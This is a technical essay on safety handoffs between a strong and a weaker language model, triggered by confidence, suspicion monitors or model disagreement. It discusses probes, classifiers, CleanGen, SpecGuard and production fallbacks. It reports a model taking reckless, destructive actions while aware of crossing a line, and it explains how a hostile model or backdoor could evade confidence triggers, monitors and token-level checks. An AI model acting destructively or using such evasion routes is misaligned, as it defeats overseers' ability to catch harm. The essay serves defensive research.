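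One remedy is to stop the reasoning once a small program that reads the model's internal activations estimates that the answer has settled. On a set of maths problems, this cut the reasoning from 173 tokens to 18 and raised the share of problems handed over from 8% to 26%. Accuracy rose from 86% to 89%, though part of the gain came from using the better model more often.

In a safety handoff, where the second model is the weaker one, stopping the strong model's reasoning early would make the system less useful. The strong model's work would get worse (on Python problems, early stopping without handoffs cut accuracy from 72% to 62%), and the weak model would take over more often. An operator might instead measure the strong model's confidence partway through its reasoning and still let it finish.

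### When confidence beats a random choice

A confidence trigger should at least do better than handing over the same number of tasks at random. Let r be the share of tasks handed over, and let Δ be the weak model's accuracy minus the strong model's. The advantage over random handoffs is then:

gain in accuracy = r × (Δ on the tasks handed over − Δ on all tasks)

In the web shop's case, the strong model completes 90% of tasks and the weak model 60%, so Δ on all tasks is −0.3. Suppose that on the tenth of tasks where the strong model is least confident, it completes 50% and the weak model 40%. A trigger that hands over those tasks then gives an overall completion rate 2 percentage points higher than handing over a random tenth, but 1 point lower than handing over none.

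The trigger can be worth that loss if harmful mistakes are concentrated in the same tenth of tasks. Of the 10,000 tasks in the earlier example, 100 would end in harm. Assume all of these are honest mistakes and 60 are among the 1,000 tasks where the model is least confident. Handing those 1,000 over would lose 94 completed tasks and prevent 60 harms, worth 1,800 completed tasks at H = 30. Handing over 1,000 tasks at random would lose 297 completed tasks and prevent about 10 harms, worth 300.

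*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested handoffs with models playing the computer game Doom. Fast models chose commands such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and the 30% of choices with the lowest confidence went to a slower reasoning model. A choice counted as right if it agreed with a rule-based program. Across 18 combinations of model and option order, the gain in accuracy over random handoffs rose with the AUROC of the fast model's confidence (rank correlation 0.87). When Bailo chose the fast model and the share of handoffs using separate games, the gain was 13 percentage points, or 8 with the options in random order.

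Good calibration did not guarantee a useful trigger. Five of the fast models had similar accuracy, between 54% and 60%, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the best-calibrated of the five had an AUROC of only 0.68. Shen proved that recalibrating scores without changing the order of cases does not change the possible trade-offs between handoffs and errors. The operator can learn from the recalibration what a score of 0.9 means, but the scores become no better at finding errors.

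The model with an AUROC of 0.89 was right in 98% of the situations where it should have fought and in none of those where it should have left through the exit. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones. Always handing over exit decisions would probably have worked about as well as handing over when confidence was low. Before relying on confidence, the operator of a coding agent could check whether deciding by type of task, such as login code or page layouts, gives the same benefit.

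Handing over based on a model's confidence can also do worse than handing over at random. Gupta and colleagues scored each rule by answer quality across all possible handoff rates. On trivia questions, the summed log-probability scored 13% below random handoffs, while the average per token scored 4% above. On questions in Swahili, the sum scored 10% above random and the average 5% below. An operator therefore has to test a confidence measure on the actual work before trusting it.

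### Intervening only when the guide is confident

Nudging brings in the weak model when the strong model is uncertain. TUSA, the method in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead lets a small guide model intervene only when its own confidence is relatively high.

The guide is a network of about 4 million parameters that gives a probability of accepting or rejecting each token the strong model proposes. If it rejects a token, it evaluates the strong model's next most probable token in the same way. This is a veto rather than a full handoff, because every word still comes from the strong model. An earlier method, MARA, consulted the same guide at every token. Zhu and colleagues found that the guide gave accepting and rejecting nearly equal probabilities most of the time, so consulting it constantly often replaced good tokens unnecessarily.

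TUSA's gate multiplies two numbers. The first is the guide's confidence, C = log 2 − H, where H is the entropy of its two probabilities. C is 0 when the guide is evenly split and about 0.37 when it gives 90% to one option. The second is the rarity of the proposed token, S, which runs from 0 for the commonest tokens to 1 for the rarest. The guide's verdict counts if:

C × S ≥ α × (average of C × S over the last ten tokens)

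Common words such as "the" therefore usually go unchecked, while a word like "trafficking" is likely to be checked. The setting α controls how often the guide can intervene. Because the threshold moves with recent scores, the gate measures relative confidence. If the guide's confidence score C halved on every token, the same tokens would still pass the gate, so a guide that is never very sure can still overrule the strong model.

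Zhu and colleagues tested TUSA on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the best settings, the gate opened on 27% to 67% of tokens. On three safety benchmarks, TUSA beat guidance applied at the same number of random positions by an average of 6 to 12 percentage points of preference. But much of its advantage over constant guidance seems to come from word rarity. In one set of tests, using confidence alone gained at most 4.5 points over MARA, while the full gate gained 4.5 to 11 points.

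The comparison with constant guidance is less favourable to TUSA on harmlessness. For each pair of answers, a separate judge model assessed which was more helpful and which was less harmful. TUSA's answers were more harmful than MARA's on balance in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and safety benchmark, though TUSA still scored higher on overall preference in 8 of those 9. The largest drop in harmlessness was for Mistral-7B-v0.2 on the BeaverTails benchmark. In 700 comparisons, TUSA's answer was more helpful in 451 but more harmful in 418. Its net score was 29 points higher on helpfulness, 20 lower on harmlessness and 5 higher on preference.

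This happens because the preference score gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight. An answer wins if it is better on both, loses if it is worse on both, and otherwise ties. Apart from ties on a single count, the result is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on the other. An operator who cared twice as much about harmlessness as helpfulness would choose constant guidance in the BeaverTails case. Both methods may still be better than no guidance. In the same case, TUSA scored 15 points higher on harmlessness than the unguided strong model.

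### If the strong model is hostile

If the trigger uses the strong model's own confidence, a hostile model can evade it without information about the threshold or the weak model, because high-confidence outputs will not set off the trigger at any practical setting. The model does not have to do less damage, and it may not have to conceal anything, since a model that reliably behaves a certain way in some situation will usually be confident when it does so. In the 10,000-task example, if all 100 harms came with high confidence, handing over the least confident tenth of tasks would lose 100 completed tasks and prevent no harm.

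The trigger may still make it harder for a model to cause harm at random, but this depends on how the operator measures uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 99.9% to a harmless token and 0.1% to a harmful one, so that sampling picks the harmful one about once in a thousand tries. The top-token probability is 99.9% every time and the entropy is close to zero, so neither measure would reveal the harmful choice. The probability of the chosen token would reveal it, because it would be only 0.1%. An operator who uses that measure forces a hostile model to be consistent about the harm it does, which makes the behaviour easier for testers to reproduce.

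The strongest argument for confidence triggers is that honest mistakes are common and these triggers can catch some of them with very little effort. If the tasks the model is least confident about account for most of the accidental harm, handing them over is worthwhile even though it doesn't prevent deliberate harm. The operator has to leave the trigger out of any estimate of protection against a hostile model.

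The weak model's confidence is also harder for the strong model to control, because the strong model does not compute it. It can be informative too. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Shrivastava and others in which token probabilities from a different, weaker model were a better guide to uncertainty than confidence stated in words. For honest mistakes, the operator can compare the two models' confidence, as Narasimhan and colleagues did. If both are unsure, asking a person is probably better than handing over.

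Even so, the strong model can influence the weak model's confidence through the text the weak model reads. The two models are more closely linked in TUSA, where the guide reads the strong model's internal activations and the strong model's recent tokens help set the threshold. A weak model that sees only the user's request and the original files would be more independent, but its confidence would only show how far to trust its own answer. If the weak model is confident about a line of login code, that is no evidence about the strong model's version of the line until the system compares the two.

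## Handing over when a monitor is suspicious

A trigger based on a monitor's suspicion score can fire even when the strong model shows no uncertainty in its output. Anthropic has used such a trigger publicly in Claude Fable 5 since June 2026, so the evidence comes from real use as well as tests.

### Classifiers and probes

One kind of monitor is a classifier, here a separate language model that reads text and estimates the probability of harm. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block.

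A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how much of the conversation it reads. An older Anthropic system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, so the second judged each answer without seeing the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. It cost 50% more to run. Testers who tried to defeat the safeguards found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate, though two failures are too few for a precise comparison.

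The other kind of monitor is a probe, a small calculation on the strong model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe computes:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The strong model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

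Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the score has to be right at every token. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's raw output over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the positions where its score was highest. The probe can then give the opening a low score, and a single odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

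They compared the monitors on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats. The best probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of the attempts, nearly matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Averaging the two scores worked much better than either alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to miss different harmful answers.

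### Monitoring in two stages

Running a careful monitor on every exchange takes a lot of computing time, while a lightweight one raises too many false alarms. A two-stage system uses the lightweight monitor to select which exchanges the careful one should examine. An alarm at the first stage then uses only some extra computing time, so the operator can set the first threshold very low.

In Anthropic's version, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The final score combined the two, with slightly more weight on the probe. During a month of real traffic, in which the system scored exchanges without acting on them, it flagged 0.05% of them, or fewer than one in 100 of those that reached the second stage. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier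 on everything.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for Anthropic's classifiers. But they also list 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which suggests that most of the drop came from something other than the two stages. Either way, a rate this low reduces usefulness very little. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, a flag rate of 0.05% means five handoffs. Even if all five were false alarms, they would reduce the number of completed tasks by 1.5, compared with about 150 for the monitor in that example.

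A low flag rate is no evidence of a low miss rate, so the operator has to measure misses separately. In about 1,700 hours of work, testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the two-stage system and found one serious failure. No single method got answers to all eight target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence about determined users seeking information on weapons, but other kinds of harm may be harder to recognise.

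Google DeepMind's system for Gemini looks for one of those, help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave their probe two thresholds. With s for the probe's score, the rule is:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the request as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask a language model to decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, treat the request as harmful

About 8% of requests fell in the middle band and went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. In Anthropic's design, the first stage can clear an exchange but cannot block one. Google's probe can do both, so Flash does not review false alarms with very high scores.

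The table shows the errors of the probe and of Flash when each worked alone.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on requests rewritten to avoid detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |

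Kramár and colleagues summarise these results as overall errors of 2.6% and 2.0%. These figures are much lower than most of the miss rates because false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as misses. That weighting can be reasonable when harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it implies that one miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If one in 100 is harmful, it implies that a miss is only as bad as about ten. An operator who copied the weights without checking how common harm is could therefore set a far laxer threshold than intended.

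The Gemini tests also show that a probe can easily fail on inputs unlike its training data. The simplest probe, which averaged its score over the whole request, missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts because the harmful part hardly affected the average. A probe that used the score of the most suspicious ten-token stretch missed 3%. Coding agents often work with very long inputs, so their operators need to test probes on inputs of that length.

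Neither design solves the problem of people who adapt to the monitor. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". This sounds more pessimistic than Anthropic's results, but the two teams studied different subjects. Harmful security work looks a lot like harmless security work, so it is difficult to catch the harmful work without also blocking the harmless work.

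### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, 2026, with monitors that hand some requests to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The monitors covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the earlier system's 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new monitors cover far more topics.

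For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same two stages as before, a probe followed by a classifier. Handing over helps here mainly because the weak model is less capable, and the size of that gap varies by task. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 managed 8.8%. In another test, where the models had to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time. A handoff would prevent most of the harm in the first case but very little in the second, where the weak model's own risk of harm, q in the earlier threshold formula, is too large to ignore.

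Anthropic set the thresholds so that the monitors would fire on many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin reduces misses, and someone who gets slightly past the monitor will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology, arguing that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise monitor. By that reasoning, a crude handoff rule can increase usefulness if the operator would otherwise not release the strong model.

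*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much handing over lowers performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that they diverted about 15% of tasks, three times the limit Anthropic gave for an average session. People who do technical work therefore probably lose more than the average suggests. But the overall loss on this test was under one percentage point, because Opus 4.8 could do many of the same tasks.

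The monitors soon became stricter. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

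By Anthropic's own account, that change prevented little direct harm. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the weak model can do what the strong model did, handing over gains almost nothing, so the extra false alarms have almost no benefit to offset them. The stricter classifier may still have been worthwhile if similar methods could have unlocked something that only Fable 5 can do, or if the government would not otherwise have lifted the controls.

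In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology monitor. It rewrote the rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses are exempt, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handoffs by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results or symptoms, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the weak model for biology.

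An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, which lets more harm through, or by improving the monitor, which doesn't necessarily do so. Anthropic describes its update as mainly an improvement and says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests. But it published no miss rates, so the effect on safety is unclear, and the 85% shows only how much usefulness users regained.

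Some fallback models now have fallbacks of their own. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 hands some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though it answers biology questions itself. The same model can therefore be trusted for biology but untrusted for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, leaves the user to decide whether to retry a held-up request with the weaker model. Claude users can get something similar by turning off automatic switching. A flagged conversation then pauses until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Pausing lets users clarify the request and keep the better model, but dishonest users get that chance too. It also suits conversations better than agents that work unattended, because a paused agent does nothing until someone returns. The companies' monitors are fairly similar. As Cunningham and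 colleagues note, OpenAI also uses two stages, though its first only checks whether the topic is dangerous.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, hidden from users, that applied to requests for help developing frontier language models. Fable 5 answered these requests itself instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic made it less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's activations. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

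After strong criticism, Anthropic announced on June 11 that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's original reasoning that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false alarms, and ready sooner.

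The technical part of this argument is sound, because every handoff notice shows which side of the threshold a request fell on, and somebody who sends enough requests can learn roughly where the threshold is. But hiding the safeguard makes each false alarm worse. A user who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the code may put the degraded code straight into a product instead of checking it more carefully or asking elsewhere. Outsiders also can't count the false alarms, so users have to take the developer's word that there are few.

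Operators can make probing harder without hiding anything. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, even if the model has written nothing, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says false alarms are least common. It also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

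If the worry is the strong model itself, it matters whether that model learns of the handoff. An operator could notify the user on screen and leave the notice out of any text that the strong model reads. Fable 5's design partly hides the handoff from the strong model, though by accident. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that later turns of the conversation stay with the weak model, so the strong model does not normally see what happened. But a user of the Claude apps can switch back, and the strong model then reads a conversation that includes the weak model's answer. Also, when several agents work on one job, only the flagged agent changes model. The others continue with the strong model and may notice a difference in the flagged agent's work.

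### From hostile users to a hostile model

These systems were all built to stop users who want to do harm, not a strong model that pursues its own aims. Anthropic assesses that second risk separately. Its alignment tests mostly examine Mythos 5 without the monitors, and it concludes that the risk is very low largely because of how the model behaved in those tests.

Part of the engineering would still be useful. Two stages would make it practical to check every action of an agent, and a monitor that recognises malicious code could flag it whether or not the user had asked for it. The test results are harder to transfer, because a hostile model only has to get past the monitor, while a user who wants help with an attack also has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Some of the 198,000 failed attempts against Anthropic's system probably failed because the model refused.

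The request also becomes less informative. An exchange classifier does better than one that reads only answers because a user's request often shows what the answer is for. But if the web shop asks for a repair to its login page and the strong model adds a security hole, the request makes the edit look more innocent. The Gemini monitor would not help here, because it scores only the model's input.

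Timing also matters more. In one of Anthropic's tests of attempts to develop attacks against browser software, the monitors flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. That may be early enough to stop a user whose attack needs many more steps, but it would be too late to stop an agent that can do serious damage with one command. Also, if a monitor flags an answer from Fable 5 partway through, the weak model keeps the text already written and continues from there.

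The strong model may have less control over the signal from a probe than over the signal from an output classifier. A classifier reads text that the strong model wrote and could have worded differently. A probe reads activations, which the strong model also produces, but it is less clear that a model could shape them deliberately. Activations may also contain evidence that the text lacks. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, Anthropic found evidence in its activations that it was aware of crossing a line.

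That makes probes promising, but a probe has to learn from examples. Developers have thousands of examples of users asking for harmful things, but hardly any of a capable model secretly working against them. Anthropic reports no sign that Mythos 5 has unexpected goals. Developers would have to train the probe on staged examples, and they could not be sure that real hostility would produce the same activations.

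To avoid a handoff, the strong model would need to know what the monitor misses. It might be able to work this out without trial and error if it understands the text better than the monitor does. Monitors are usually smaller than the models they check. For example, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 checks Sonnet 4.5. A small classifier might detect that the login page no longer requires a password but miss a flaw that depends on how several files work together. But recognising a flaw is often easier than designing one, and a probe can use the strong model's own understanding of the code. Both advantages narrow the gap between the monitor and the model, but nobody has measured by how much when the model is trying to deceive.

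### What hiding costs

Defenders of monitoring can reply that hiding harmful work from a monitor tends to make the work worse. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, applying two methods that testers had used against the older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other.

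The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Above that baseline, the model kept about half of its ability with the first method and 15% with the second. If the damage a hostile model can do shrinks in the same proportion, and all 100 harms in the 10,000-task example escaped the monitor, they would do as much damage as 49 full-sized harms with the first method or 15 with the second. The monitor missed only 10 harms when they were accidental, so it would protect less than that result suggested. At H = 30, the combined system would still be worth about 7,290 completed tasks with the first method or 8,310 with the second, compared with 5,940 for the weak model alone.

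A hostile model may well lose less ability than this. The two methods reduced the model's ability by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find others that preserve more of it. An adversary will use whichever method it knows that preserves the most ability, so the average loss across known methods is a poor guide to how much it would lose.

The experiment also measured a drawback of disguising harmful output, which applies mainly to information. A user who wants instructions for a weapon needs a detailed, correct and understandable answer, and disguising it makes all three harder to achieve. A security hole only has to work, so the strong model could write the rest of the login code without the shop seeing any drop in quality.

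The reply is more convincing for harm that takes a lot of work. 10a Labs, a company that tested Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic, found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern of an attack once enough pieces appeared together. A monitor would have many chances to catch a model building something large and dangerous, but only one to catch a small change to a sensitive file, which may look like an ordinary mistake. Unless someone also checks some unflagged outputs at random, such a miss may never be discovered.

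So in the web shop, a monitor protects least where a small edit can do the most damage. The operator could lower the threshold for the files that handle logins, but a lower threshold won't catch an edit that the monitor rates as harmless. A blunter option is to give the weak model every request that concerns those files, much as Anthropic did with biology at launch. If the operator sorts the requests before the strong model has written anything, a hostile model cannot influence the trigger. But the shop then gets the weak model's work on all its login code, including the large majority that the strong model would have written correctly.

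## Handing over when the two models disagree

A disagreement trigger only has to detect that the strong model is about to write something the weak model almost certainly would not, whereas a monitor has to recognise harm. Researchers have tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody trains into a model to appear only when a request contains a secret cue. A backdoored model is a reasonable stand-in for a hostile one because it passes ordinary tests and then reliably does harm when the cue appears.

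### CleanGen

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, check a possibly backdoored strong model against a less capable reference model, token by token. Let s(v) be the probability that the strong model gives to the token v it has chosen, and w(v) the probability that the reference model gives to v after the same text. The reference model replaces the token if:

s(v) / w(v) ≥ 20

The strong model writes four tokens, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for all four in a single pass. The software discards the first token whose ratio reaches 20 and everything after it. The reference model then supplies one token, and the strong model continues from there. Generation took about 30% longer on average.

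The table shows results for five backdoors. Attack success is the share of test requests on which the model produced what the attacker wanted, and helpfulness is a score out of 10 on a standard set of questions.

| Backdoor | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CleanGen | Helpfulness, no defence | Helpfulness, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
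| Extra line of code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Harmful answers in long chats | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Harmful answers to single requests | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

On harmless requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens with the reference model's. It replaced even fewer for the code backdoor, where the harmful part was a single short line. Those few replacements stopped the attack, but counting them would not have revealed it.

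These results make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the reference models that Li and colleagues tried had 7 or 13 billion parameters, while the backdoored models had 7 billion, so handing over reduced quality little or not at all. With the best of the 13-billion models as the reference, helpfulness rose in all five cases. Quality would likely suffer more if the weak model were much weaker than the strong one. Second, the backdoored models came from earlier papers, and nobody had trained them to defeat this check. Attack success stayed at 4% or less for every threshold from 5 to 50, which suggests that the harmful tokens had ratios far above 50. A model that adapted to the check would keep those ratios lower.

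Later tests gave mixed results. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) ran CleanGen with the same threshold against three newer backdoors in Llama 2. Attack success fell from 90–99.6% to zero, with almost no change in quality. According to the paper, this holds only with a trusted reference model suited to the task and access to token probabilities. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found that about 70% of attacks still worked when the harmful output was an ordinary wrong answer to the task, and that accuracy on harmless inputs could fall by up to 28 percentage points.

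The first of those failures probably occurred because the ratio has an upper limit. The strong model's probability cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot reach 20 on any token to which the weak model gives more than 5%. If the task is to choose between two labels, the weak model will often give the wrong label more than 5%. The drop in accuracy probably occurred because the reference model had learned a different task, so it replaced good tokens with bad ones.

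*ConfGuard* (2025), a later detector, doesn't use a second model. It looks for stretches of abnormally high and steady confidence, which appeared in its experiments when a backdoored model generated its target text. Although an ordinary confidence trigger looks for low confidence instead, *ConfGuard* still depends entirely on probabilities that the strong model produces.

### Why speculative decoding gives no protection

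Many AI services already run a small model alongside a large one. In speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up a large model, the small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. The large model determines the final output, and the check is designed to reproduce that model's behaviour exactly, so it is not a safety check even though both models process every token.

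Take the strong model as the large one and the weak model as the small one. The weak model drafts a token v with probability w(v), and the strong model accepts it with probability min(1, s(v)/w(v)). After a rejection, the system picks a replacement from the tokens that the strong model rates higher than the weak model does, in proportion to s(v) − w(v). The chance of v appearing is therefore:

min(s(v), w(v)) + max(0, s(v) − w(v)) = s(v)

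Suppose the strong model gives a harmful token a probability of 50% and the weak model gives it 1%. In speculative decoding, the token gets through as a draft 1% of the time and as a replacement another 49% of the time. CleanGen would compute a ratio of 50 and remove it. Speculative decoding rejects tokens that are too probable under the weak model relative to the strong one, while CleanGen does the reverse.

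Li and colleagues ran speculative decoding on the same five backdoors. Attack success ranged from 8% to 85%, and for three of the five it was higher than with no defence. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a harmful draft model could corrupt a safe large one. With greedy decoding, a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers led to exactly the same output as an ordinary one in all 4,006 samples. By the same logic, a trustworthy draft model cannot make a hostile large model safer.

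The record of acceptances and rejections can still be used to trigger a handover. The probability that the strong model accepts a draft is Σ min(s(v), w(v)), the overlap between the two models' distributions. This equals one minus their total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) records the share of accepted drafts for each request and raises an alarm when it is unusually low. The system can then send the request to a safer fallback. A service that already uses speculative decoding needs no extra model computation to track this share.

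This signal had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97 on four kinds of backdoor, slightly below CleanGen's on three of them. It wrongly flagged between 3% and 10% of ordinary answers at thresholds that caught 95% of the backdoored ones. That is roughly as good as the monitor in the 10,000-task example, which caught 90% of harms with 5% false alarms. The AUROC was still 0.93 when the backdoor wrote normal-looking Python that switched off a security check. It was only 0.57, close to chance, when the backdoor worked a favoured brand into otherwise natural conversation, and CleanGen did little better there (0.66).

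Wen and colleagues use a theorem to argue that a backdoor cannot be both effective and hidden. Under the theorem, acceptance falls by at least the distance that the backdoor moves the strong model, minus twice the normal distance between the two models. This guarantee is weak in practice. In one of their tests, the strong model accepted about 66% of drafts in ordinary use, which implies a normal distance of roughly 0.34. The theorem then gives no guarantee until the backdoor has moved more than 0.68 of the probability, and one bad line in a page of code moves far less than that on average. In the experiments, most backdoors trained to avoid detection lost most of their effect, but one still worked 92% of the time while the detection AUROC fell to 0.56, close to chance.

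### Switching between two ways of combining the models

A handoff can be partial. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025), the trigger determines how much weight each model gets. The weak model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, has learned to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. It drafts tokens, and a combination of the two models accepts or rejects them. The trigger is the match ratio, which is the share of the last seven tokens that the weak model drafted and the combination accepted.

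While the match ratio is high, the system mostly chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. If none of the strong model's few favourite tokens is on that shared list, it uses the strong model's own list, so that the weak model can't block a good answer simply by not having thought of it. When the match ratio falls below a threshold, which itself changes as the answer gets longer, the system considers the top tokens of either model. A refusal can then win even if the strong model rates it as very unlikely. In both modes the score of a token is:

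(1 − α) × s(v) + α × w(v)

For the Llama-2 models, α was 0.3 in the first mode and 0.8 in the second. The second mode is close to a full handoff to the weak model. A token that the weak model gives a 50% probability scores at least 0.4, while a token that only the strong model gives any probability scores at most 0.2.

With Llama-2-13b as the strong model, the share of harmful answers fell from 32% to 5% in tests where the answer already began with 20 tokens of harmful text. Combining the two models was also about 30% faster than using the strong model alone, and for the smaller Llama-2 model it hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. But the score on maths problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. Wang and colleagues describe usefulness as largely intact, which is fair for general conversation, where scores fell by about 1% or less. Losing nearly a fifth of the correct answers in maths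 is a lot for a coding agent, however, because its work is probably more like maths than conversation.

In *Divergence Decoding* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a specialist science model writes by default, and a general reasoning model takes over completely at each token where the two disagree enough. The paper measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and ranges from zero, for complete agreement, to log 2, or about 0.69. On expert-level chemistry questions, the specialist alone got 15% right, the generalist alone 24% and the combination 38%.

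The proof that such a combination can beat both models assumes that the generalist is never far from the ideal distribution, so any large disagreement must come from the specialist's error. This assumption usually fails in a safety handoff because the model that takes over is the weaker one. When the two disagree sharply about a difficult piece of code, the weak model is most likely the one that is wrong.

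Comparing whole distributions can also hide a rare harmful token. If the strong model gives such a token 1%, the weak model gives it 0.001% and they agree on everything else, the divergence is only about 0.003. CleanGen's ratio would be 1,000 whenever the strong model chose that token.

### Why small differences add up

A test on each token puts no useful limit on the whole text. If each token may be up to 20 times as likely under the strong model as under the weak one, a text of T tokens may be up to 20^T times as likely. Suppose the strong model gives each token in a ten-token harmful line a probability of 95%, and the weak model gives each 5%. The ratio is 19 at every step, below the limit of 20, so CleanGen never intervenes. The strong model writes the line about 60% of the time, while the weak model would write it about once in ten trillion attempts.

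A remedy that compares the probabilities of complete outputs also adds up the ordinary differences between honest models. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chatbot that should stay on one subject. Suppose the chatbot gives each token of an acceptable answer a probability of 0.1, and a small guide model trained only on that subject gives each token 0.05. The chatbot is then twice as likely to produce each token, and about a million times as likely to produce a 20-token answer. A fixed limit on this ratio would reject nearly every long answer.

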